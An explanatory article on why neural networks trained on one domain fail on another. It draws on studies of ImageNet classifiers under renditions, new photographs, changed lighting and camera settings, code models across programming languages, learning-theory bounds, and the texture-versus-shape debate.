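# Why neural networks trained on one domain often fail on another: evidence from image and code models

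## What does it mean for a trained model to fail on a new domain?

A neural network that learns a task from examples usually does well on new examples of the same kind. On examples of another kind, its accuracy often falls, sometimes by more than half, even when a person would say the task is the same. A domain is a body of data with a common source or style, such as photographs, sketches or Python programs. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution.

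An image classifier that does well on photographs can fail on other depictions of the same kinds of object. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer baseline network, on 200 classes of object. It misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs but 63.9% of drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions. Code models can have similar trouble moving between programming languages. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1 extra training on problems answered in one programming language. Its scores on the same kind of problems answered in other languages rose little or even dropped.

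### Training and the held-out test

Training starts from a collection of examples, each made up of an input x (an image, say) and the right output y (the word "dog"). The network is a function f with millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the training program computes the average loss over all n examples,

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

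then changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers this average, and repeats the step many thousands of times. The procedure is known as empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is the expected loss over the whole distribution behind the examples, and the average over a finite sample stands in for it. Any set of weights with a low average will do, however the network arrives at its answers.

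To check a trained network, developers set some examples aside at random before training and measure the network's accuracy on them. This held-out test detects a network that has only memorised its training set. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good score as a guarantee about average performance on future data from that source, and this guarantee does not extend to data from other sources.

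In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also give the right answers on a held-out set with the same layout, so testing on that set can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. A rule that works on the training distribution and on standard tests but fails when the distribution shifts is a shortcut. Which shortcut a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which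 applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have used position here.

The same gap in the test exists for full-scale networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty ResNet-50s that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices at the start of training. On ordinary held-out photographs, all fifty performed nearly equally, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's rank on the first test poorly predicted its rank on the second, so choosing a network by held-out accuracy would have done little to find one that handled pixelation well. Other shifts spread the networks far less. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in odd poses and cluttered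 rooms, the standard deviation was only about twice that on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

### Domains, covariate shift and concept shift

How finely to divide data into domains is a practical decision. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets for studying shifts that occur in real use. It treats each camera as a domain in wildlife photographs, each hospital in tissue slides, and each repository in a code-completion task with 8,421 repositories. The training data are then a mixture of domains in certain proportions. The test data may contain the same domains in different proportions, or domains absent from training, which are the main concern here.

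*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a distribution over inputs and a function that assigns each input its label. Either the distribution or the function can change from one domain to another.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links input to label stays the same. A pencil sketch of a dog looks unlike a photograph of one, but "dog" is the right label for both. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) puts most of the shifted test sets for photograph classifiers in this class. An example in code is a model that learns to judge whether Python programs solve a given problem and is then tested on Go programs. The text looks different, but what makes a program correct is the same.

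In concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes between domains. A British picture library may file a photograph of a match under "football", while an American one files it under "soccer" and keeps "football" for another sport. In code, the expression `7 / 2` evaluates to 3.5 in Python 3 and to 3 in Ruby, so a model that predicts what programs print must give a different answer for each language, even when the text is identical. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as a movement of the boundaries between classes, and argues that a model inevitably needs a later round of learning, with information about the change, to cope with it. That seems right for the Ruby case, because no amount of Python code would show a model how Ruby divides whole numbers.

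Real shifts often change both the inputs and the correct output for a given input. Moving from Python to Ruby changes how programs look and also what some expressions evaluate to. Djolonga and colleagues suspect that the shift to ObjectNet is also more than covariate shift, because in a cluttered room it can be hard to tell which object the label should name.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) identifies a deeper difficulty with the distinction. Concept shift is usually measured by how much the training domain's rule and the test domain's rule disagree on the same inputs. If the training domain contains only photographs and the test domain only sketches, they share no inputs. The photograph rule then gives no definite label for a sketch, so the measured concept shift can take any value. Chen and Xia instead pair inputs across the two domains so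 that the total distance between partners is small, then compare the labels within each pair. The claim that photographs and sketches follow the same rule therefore rests on a human judgement that a drawn dog counts as a dog, not on the photographs alone.

### The models, the data and the stages of training

Much of the evidence on images concerns ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. Nearly all of them are photographs because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. ImageNet is therefore convenient for studying failure on a new domain, since drawings are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on it.

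CLIP models learn from captions instead of fixed classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first of them on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model learns to encode each image similarly to its own caption and differently from the other captions in the batch. To classify a new image, it encodes the names or descriptions of the candidate classes and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. Researchers outside OpenAI, which developed CLIP, often train similar models on LAION, a family of public datasets of hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images.

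Most current models are trained in more than one stage. Pretraining is a long first run on broad data, and fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on narrower data, such as ImageNet. Wu and colleagues describe the standard recipe for code models as pretraining on huge amounts of text and code, then fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes a program for a problem, a checker runs the program on test cases, and the training algorithm uses the pass or fail result to make successful kinds of answer more likely. The usual score for code models is pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled program solves. Because one sample is a noisy measure, Wu and colleagues drew eight programs per problem and treated each as a separate attempt.

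### Effective robustness

Comparing models only by their accuracy on shifted data mixes up how accurate they were before the shift with how much accuracy they lost. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted data because it started 10 points higher, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost 5.

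Taori and colleagues therefore ask how a model does compared with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet classifiers on the standard test against their accuracy on shifted data, and found that the points lay close to a line. (They drew the axes on a logit scale, ln(x/(1−x)), on which the step from 90% to 95% counts for more than the step from 50% to 55%.) The fitted line gives a prediction β for any in-distribution accuracy, and the effective robustness of a model f is the difference

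ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy under shift. Take an invented case. A model scores 75% on photographs, and the line predicts 45% on sketches for models at that level. If the model scores 60% on sketches, its effective robustness is 15 points. If it scores 45%, its effective robustness is zero, whatever its makers say about it.

A training method can raise effective robustness, ρ, while making the model less accurate on both the original and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate distortions of the image. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but for ResNet-50s this training lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness,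 which is accuracy under shift with the method minus accuracy under shift without it. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

Effective robustness also depends on the choice of in-distribution test, which became important once researchers began comparing models with different training data. A figure for it means little unless that test is named. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the order reversed with a test set made from YFCC. Each group scored relatively low on the test drawn from the other's training data, so the line predicted too low an accuracy under shift, and the group's actual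 accuracy looked like extra robustness. Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from both tests at once, using a plane instead of a line.

### What theory guarantees

Effective robustness describes models after the fact. Learning theory tries to say in advance how badly a model can do on a new domain, and the best-known result is the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. It applies to classification into two classes by a rule h from some fixed class of rules H, for example all the functions that a given network can compute:

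target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ.

The source is the domain of the training data, and the target is the new domain. Source error is the share of mistakes on the source domain, which a held-out test estimates. The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ with respect to the rules in H. For any two rules in H, we can compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½ d. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a rule that does well on the target. The full statement has a further term for the uncertainty in estimating d from finite samples.

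To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. This rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

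If the source error is 5%, ½ d is 30% and λ is 4%, the upper bound on the target error is 39%, though the true error might be 6%. The bound is usually even looser for large networks, because a very flexible class is likely to contain two networks that agree on nearly every photograph and disagree on nearly every sketch. In that case ½ d is close to 100%, and the bound doesn't rule out any target error. Computing λ also requires labels from the target domain, which are often unavailable.

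*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) argues that bounds based on the discrepancy between domains rarely guarantee high accuracy on the target. Such bounds allow for the worst case, which is reasonable when the domains are unrelated, but they do not explain why many large models do well on targets that differ visibly from their training data. Explaining that success requires some assumption. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) states that no bound on error under shift is possible without assumptions.

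Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that some projection of the inputs, unknown to the learner, unites the two domains. The 2024 preprint of *Beyond Discrepancy* gives one version with three conditions. The projection must keep everything needed to classify the source as well as possible, it must place every target input near some source input, and inputs that it places close together must have the same best label, whichever domain they come from. Given such a projection, a learner can label each target input by its nearest source neighbours and, with enough source data, get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible target error, even if the raw inputs of the two domains never overlap.

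The hard part is finding the projection. The preprint illustrates this with points on a plane and a choice between keeping the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. The same problem arises with photographs of cows and camels if a learner can keep either the animal or the background. If the training photographs show both animals on both grass and sand, the background does not predict the label, and source data alone rule it out. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, both choices work perfectly on the source data, so the learner needs target data to choose between them. Unlabelled target photographs are enough if they show the animals in snow, because snow resembles no background in the training set. But if they show cows on sand and camels on grass, every animal and background looks familiar, and only labelled target examples can show which choice is right. A few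 may be enough. In the preprint's analysis, the number required depends mainly on how rich the set of candidate projections is and grows only logarithmically with the amount of source data.

The theorems do not establish whether a suitable projection exists for photographs and sketches, or for Python and Go, which is an empirical question. They do help distinguish the two most common explanations for failures on new domains. If models fail because they learn surface correlations, the network could learn a projection that unites the domains, but training has found a different one that fits the source equally well. The network has not formed a uniting projection if models fail because they lack shared representations.

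## How much accuracy do ImageNet classifiers lose on drawings, new photographs and changed lighting?

An image classifier can lose anywhere from a few points of accuracy to most of its accuracy on a new domain, depending on what changes. Many of the measurements date from 2019 to 2021 and are of networks trained only on ImageNet. Some newer models score far higher on the same tests.

### Drawings, toys and other renditions

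ResNet-50's 63.9% error rate on renditions was measured on ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 images in 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for the images, mainly on Flickr, by combining ImageNet class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Paid online workers picked out the images that showed the class, and graduate students then checked the labels by hand. The researchers preferred classes with plenty of renditions, such as strawberries rather than radiators, and classes different enough that a wrong answer is a serious mistake. Using all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have required annotators to tell cartoons of Norwich terriers from those of Norfolk terriers.

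Hendrycks and colleagues then compared error rates on the renditions with error rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Error on photographs (%) | Error on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| with pretraining on ten times more labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| with training against tiny deliberate distortions | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| with random speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
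| with style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a deeper network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

The additional labelled data came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million images, and lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points. Making the network deeper helped more. Training against tiny distortions gave the highest error on renditions, and it produced the smallest gap between the two columns only because it raised the error on photographs so much.

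The lowest error came from combining two kinds of data augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment, which add altered copies of the images to the training data. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the image, reducing the number of colour levels or inverting the brightest pixels. DeepAugment passes each image through a separate network that outputs an image, and damages that network at random, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, so the label still applies, but its textures and fine detail are distorted. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one built to compress and reconstruct images and another built to increase their resolution, and trained the classifier on the clean images and a distorted copy from each network. The choice of network does not seem to matter much,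 since even untrained networks with random weights produced useful distortions.

Training ResNet-50 with both augmentations cut its error on renditions by 10.7 percentage points but barely changed its error on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as support for the idea that ImageNet networks rely too heavily on texture. The network still misclassified more than half of the renditions.

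Training on other data brought much larger gains. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images cut the error of ResNeXt-101, a larger network, from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has many drawings and other artworks, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether renditions were a new domain for this network. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from images without labels. With a simple classifier on top, the model reached 91.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 88.4% on ImageNet, though ImageNet-R is easier in one respect because it has 200 classes instead of 1,000. An error rate above 60% is therefore typical of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, not of the best image models of 2025. These accuracies don't show whether the newer models generalise to drawings or have already trained on many of them.

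### New photographs of the same kinds of object

Classifiers also lose accuracy on new photographs that closely resemble the old ones. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, to reproduce the original ImageNet test. Hendrycks and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of network designs. They also cite a 2020 re-analysis by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, which found statistical biases in how the new set was assembled. After re-weighting the images to correct for these biases, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the drop at 3.6 points. On that estimate, roughly 70% of the original drop came from how the images were selected rather than from the networks' inability to handle new ones.

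Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNetV2 and the original test set. If the selection had simply favoured harder photographs, people should have done worse on ImageNetV2 too. The result does not fit easily with the re-analysis, so it is uncertain how much accuracy classifiers lose just because the photographs are new. Newer models can still show the drop. *DINOv3* reports 81.4% on ImageNetV2, seven points below the model's score on the original test set.

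A change of location can reduce accuracy much more than a change of camera or year. Hendrycks and colleagues built a dataset of storefronts from Google StreetView and trained networks from scratch to recognise 20 types of business, such as pharmacies. The 200,000 training images were all taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new type of camera. ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of new images taken under the same conditions. Each of the other test sets changed only one condition. The error rate was 28.6% with the older camera, 27.7% for images from 2017 and 28.3% for those from 2018, but 56.7% for images from France.

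Augmentation hardly helped with the French images. AugMix reduced the error to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French buildings and shopfronts look noticeably different, whereas they could find no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year. The test cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of other national differences, such as the language on the signs. Losses on new photographs vary too much for any one figure to be typical, since the same network lost about one point in one case and almost thirty in another.

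The way a photographer frames an object also affects performance. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on photographs in which garments appeared at medium size and were partly hidden, then varied the size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. ResNet-50's mean average precision, a measure for images that can contain several items, fell from 77.6 to an average of 55.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. It scored lowest on garments that appeared small (39.4) and those that were heavily hidden (41.2).

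### Changed lighting

Researchers can study lighting in isolation by photographing the same object under different lamps. NORB, a 2004 dataset, contains images of solid objects in five categories under six lighting conditions. In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on images from one of the six conditions. Averaged over six training runs, its accuracy was 88.4% under the training light and 82.2%, 46.4%, 86.2%, 58.8% and 79.5% under the other five.

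A change of light alone therefore lowered accuracy by between 2 and 42 points. Batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, lowered accuracy in the worst case further, to 37.4%. Babaiee and colleagues got better results by adding fixed filters that respond to bright spots on dark surroundings and to dark spots on bright ones. Their network scored 56.7% in the same condition and 93.3% under the training light. NORB is an extreme test, however, because the training images included no examples of how a change of light alters an object's appearance. ImageNet photographs come from many places and times of day, so networks trained on them might lose less accuracy when the light changes.

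Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures taken with a real camera. In a dark room, they showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes on a large screen and took 202,000 pictures of it. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's sensor sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and lens opening. They also took pictures with automatic exposure. The resulting dataset is called ImageNet-ES, for "environment" and "sensor".

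ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original photographs and 32.2% on the pictures taken with automatic exposure. The lamps explain little of this loss, since ResNet-50 scored 34.4% with them on and 30.0% with them off. Across the four models that Baek and colleagues compared this way, the difference was 2.4 to 4.4 points. At a fixed manual setting, which cannot adjust to the light, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points.

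Camera settings had a much larger effect. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% at the best settings and 4.5% at the worst. With the lamps off, the figures were 78.5% and 6.2%. Some of the worst pictures are so dark, bright or blurred that they have lost the features needed to recognise the object. Others still contain enough information, but the network handles it poorly. Baek and colleagues found that people could sometimes make out pictures from low-scoring settings more easily than those from high-scoring ones. The settings also leave traces in a network's representation of an image. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could identify the settings from the representations of many different models at rates well above chance.

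Because a screen produces its own light, ImageNet-ES may understate the effect of the lamps. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. They printed 1,000 of the photographs on A4 plastic banners and took 192,000 pictures of them under six lighting conditions, which differed in brightness and direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models tested on both datasets. The last column uses the single manual setting that worked best on average across all the models and both datasets.

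| Model | Original photographs | Screen, automatic exposure | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, one manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 | 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 36.2 | 64.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 30.8 | 53.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 45.5 | 74.6 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 | 82.5 |

OpenCLIP-h is a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images, and DINOv2-g, from 2023, is a predecessor of DINOv3. Both score far higher than ResNet-50 on the captured images, although all the models score within nine points of one another on the originals. Even DINOv2-g loses about 32 points on the prints when the camera sets the exposure automatically.

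The loss again depends little on which lights were on. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a CLIP model under each of the six conditions. With automatic exposure, its accuracy ranged from 34.9% to 39.4%, against 87.6% on the original photographs. They also tested Lens, a program by Baek and colleagues that takes pictures at 27 settings and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. With Lens, accuracy ranged from 58.8% to 63.3%. If the light were the main problem, we would expect accuracy to differ more between conditions.

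Much of the loss may instead come from how the researchers printed and photographed the images. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed and photographed 20 of the 1,000 images again, at two print sizes, with and without zoom. The small prints were their reconstruction of the original procedure, which the 2025 paper does not fully specify. Each used one printer dot per pixel at 600 dots per inch, so an image 500 pixels wide came out less than an inch across. The large prints were 5.1 inches wide.

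On the released pictures of these 20 images, 12 model configurations averaged 28.4% accuracy with automatic exposure. On the new pictures, the same configurations averaged 53.9% for small prints without zoom and 60.9% with zoom, and 86.3% for large prints without zoom and 87.6% with zoom. Print size and zoom alone thus changed accuracy on the new pictures by almost 34 points. Lens also lost its advantage over automatic exposure in all four cases. Yuan and colleagues took the new pictures with a different camera and different lamps, so they cannot fully explain why accuracy is so low on the released pictures, but they describe those pictures as darker and blurrier than their own.

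The lamp's power in these tests ranged from 1% to 100%. Average accuracy across that range was 87.6%, not far below the 90.7% that the models of Baek and colleagues averaged on all 1,000 original photographs. Twenty images allow only a rough comparison, but it suggests that ImageNet classifiers lose little accuracy when brightness changes, if the camera adjusts its exposure and the object fills enough of the frame. The same may not hold for solid objects, which can cast shadows on themselves as flat prints cannot. Yuan and colleagues photographed four solid objects under three kinds of light, one of them from behind, and ResNet-50 classified only half of the automatically exposed pictures correctly. With so few objects, this result only justifies running a larger test.

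### Accuracy on the original test as a predictor

The tests above each compare a handful of networks. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, enough to examine whether some kinds of model lose less accuracy than others. They separate synthetic shifts, in which a program alters existing images, from natural shifts, which use unmodified images from a different source. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from two collections of videos.

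The trend line for standard models, those trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness, fits most of the natural shifts very well. Its r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two sets of video frames. Taori and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to a poor match between the categories in those videos and ImageNet's classes.

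Learning theory gives no reason to expect such regularity, since the bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows two equally accurate classifiers to perform very differently on a new domain. A plausible explanation for the line, inferred only from the pattern, is that all the standard models learned from the same photographs. They differed mainly in design, and better designs raised accuracy on both tests. This would also explain why changing the training data was the only intervention that raised models above the line on several natural shifts.

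The way a test set's images were selected can also break the pattern. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet test set perform close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rises steeply among more accurate models. The trend changes at ResNet-50's accuracy level because the images were selected from that model's errors.

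Among high-accuracy models, the main ones above the line had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set. Their effective robustness (their distance above the line) was small, at 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 points for networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 points for a very large network that also used 300 million images from a private Google collection. More data was not enough by itself, because a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection fell 0.2 points below the line.

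These results describe the models available in 2020. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) found three models that had high accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of it under natural shifts. All three were trained on at least 400 million captioned images.

### Does augmentation help outside the laboratory?

Taori and colleagues also tested 86 models that used methods meant to improve robustness, such as augmentation or training against deliberate distortions. Most of these methods did not make models do better on natural shifts than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Success on synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of success on natural ones.

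Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed, partly because of results on ImageNet-C, a synthetic test set that applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. Two data-augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on it by about 19 percentage points. To check whether such gains carry over to real images, the researchers collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Everything that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs.

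ImageNet-R is the stronger evidence because people made its drawings and toys for their own purposes, and no program altered them. The two augmentations left ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs almost unchanged, so a trend line based on that accuracy would have predicted no improvement on renditions.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different shifts. The natural shifts of Taori and colleagues consist largely of photographs and video frames, in which objects keep their usual textures. Augmentations that distort texture and fine detail should help most when these features change, as they do in drawings and blurred pictures. The other tests by Hendrycks and colleagues fit this explanation. Augmentation helped little on the French storefronts, and in the clothing test no method improved results under shift by more than its gains on ordinary images would explain. Hendrycks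 and colleagues concluded that no single method helped across all the shifts they studied.

Evidence is mixed on whether DeepAugment and AugMix help with changes in camera settings. In the table of captured images above, the ResNet-50 with both augmentations beats the plain one by about 20 points, but Baek and colleagues list it as having also learned from ImageNet-21K, so the augmentations may not account for the whole gain. When they fine-tuned ResNet-50 themselves in the 2024 study, adding DeepAugment and AugMix to simple augmentations such as random colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Accuracy on the ImageNet-ES test rose from 49.6% to 55.8% when they replaced half of the fine-tuning images with real camera pictures from a separate part of ImageNet-ES and used only cropping, resizing and flipping.

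## Do image classifiers fail because they rely on texture?

A common explanation for why ImageNet classifiers do poorly on drawings is that they recognise objects by texture. A photograph of a cat shows fur but a line drawing usually doesn't, so a network that relies on fur will misclassify the drawing. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found that standard ImageNet networks classify images by texture when it conflicts with shape, although critics argue that the test images favour texture. Researchers also disagree about how much the networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. Training a network to favour shape does not reliably make it more robust.

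### The cue-conflict test

The usual view had been that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether local texture matters more. The networks did much worse than people on images without texture, such as silhouettes and outlines traced by an edge detector. But this result could not settle the question, because the networks might have failed only because such images look unlike anything in ImageNet.

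The researchers therefore made images that look fairly natural but give contradictory evidence. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also used 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. An animal's texture was typically its skin or fur, while the texture for a manufactured object was often many of the same object side by side, such as bottles. They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

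If the answer for that image is "cat", it counts as a shape decision, and if it is "elephant", as a texture decision. Where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of shape and texture decisions, the shape bias is

nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ).

Answers that name neither category do not count. Ten people, who saw each image only briefly and got no hint about which cue to use, had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among ImageNet networks, the shape bias was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and choose the texture.

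### Training on stylised images

The networks may rely on texture partly because classifying ImageNet photographs rarely requires more than local detail. Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can only combine evidence from small patches of an image. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

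The researchers made local detail less useful by repainting every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, objects mostly keep their shapes, but their textures no longer predict the class. When trained and tested on this dataset, the same type of BagNet scored 10.0% on the five-guess measure, while a full ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%, so its design allows it to classify by shape. It also scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which is less surprising given that its training started from ImageNet weights.

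Geirhos and colleagues argued that a preference for shape also makes networks more robust. In one set of tests, their network trained on stylised images did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on several kinds of noise and every other distortion except blur, without having trained on any of them. The results on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C fit the argument less well. The ordinary network had an error score of 76.7 (lower is better). Training on both stylised and ordinary images reduced the score to 69.3, but the network trained only on stylised images scored 77.3, despite its shape bias of 81%. If shape bias itself produced the robustness, that network should have beaten the ordinary one.

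### How training data and augmentation change the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined whether the preference for texture comes from the networks or from their training. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ambiguous images, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

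How the ImageNet photographs were prepared mattered a good deal. In standard training, the network sees a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it and cut away most of an object's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. They then returned to random crops and added other changes one at a time. The table gives the results in per cent, with each row including all the changes above it. The sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 drawings covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

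| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + augmentation of more images | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

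Simple augmentations more than tripled the shape bias without any stylised images. Accuracy on sketches also rose by 8.1 points, but not in proportion to the shape bias. Colour distortion alone accounts for 5.7 of those points, while the last two changes raised the shape bias by 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches.

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of an ordinary ResNet-50 as it processed cue-conflict images. Using a late layer, these classifiers identified the shape category for 66.2% of images and the texture category for 80.9%, where guessing would give 6.25%. The network's texture answers therefore do not come from a complete lack of shape information, but this result does not show that the network encodes shape the same way in photographs and drawings.

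### Objections to the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that cue-conflict images don't test shape against texture fairly, because style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with the texture. One of their examples is a boat repainted with the texture of chairs. A network that answers "chair" might be recognising pieces of chair. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Geirhos and colleagues had deliberately counted a crowd of objects as a texture.

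The second objection is that the texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. This gives texture an advantage because convolutional networks pool evidence from the whole image. A control experiment in the 2018 study is consistent with this objection. Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with a texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker, though the researchers found these images harder to interpret.

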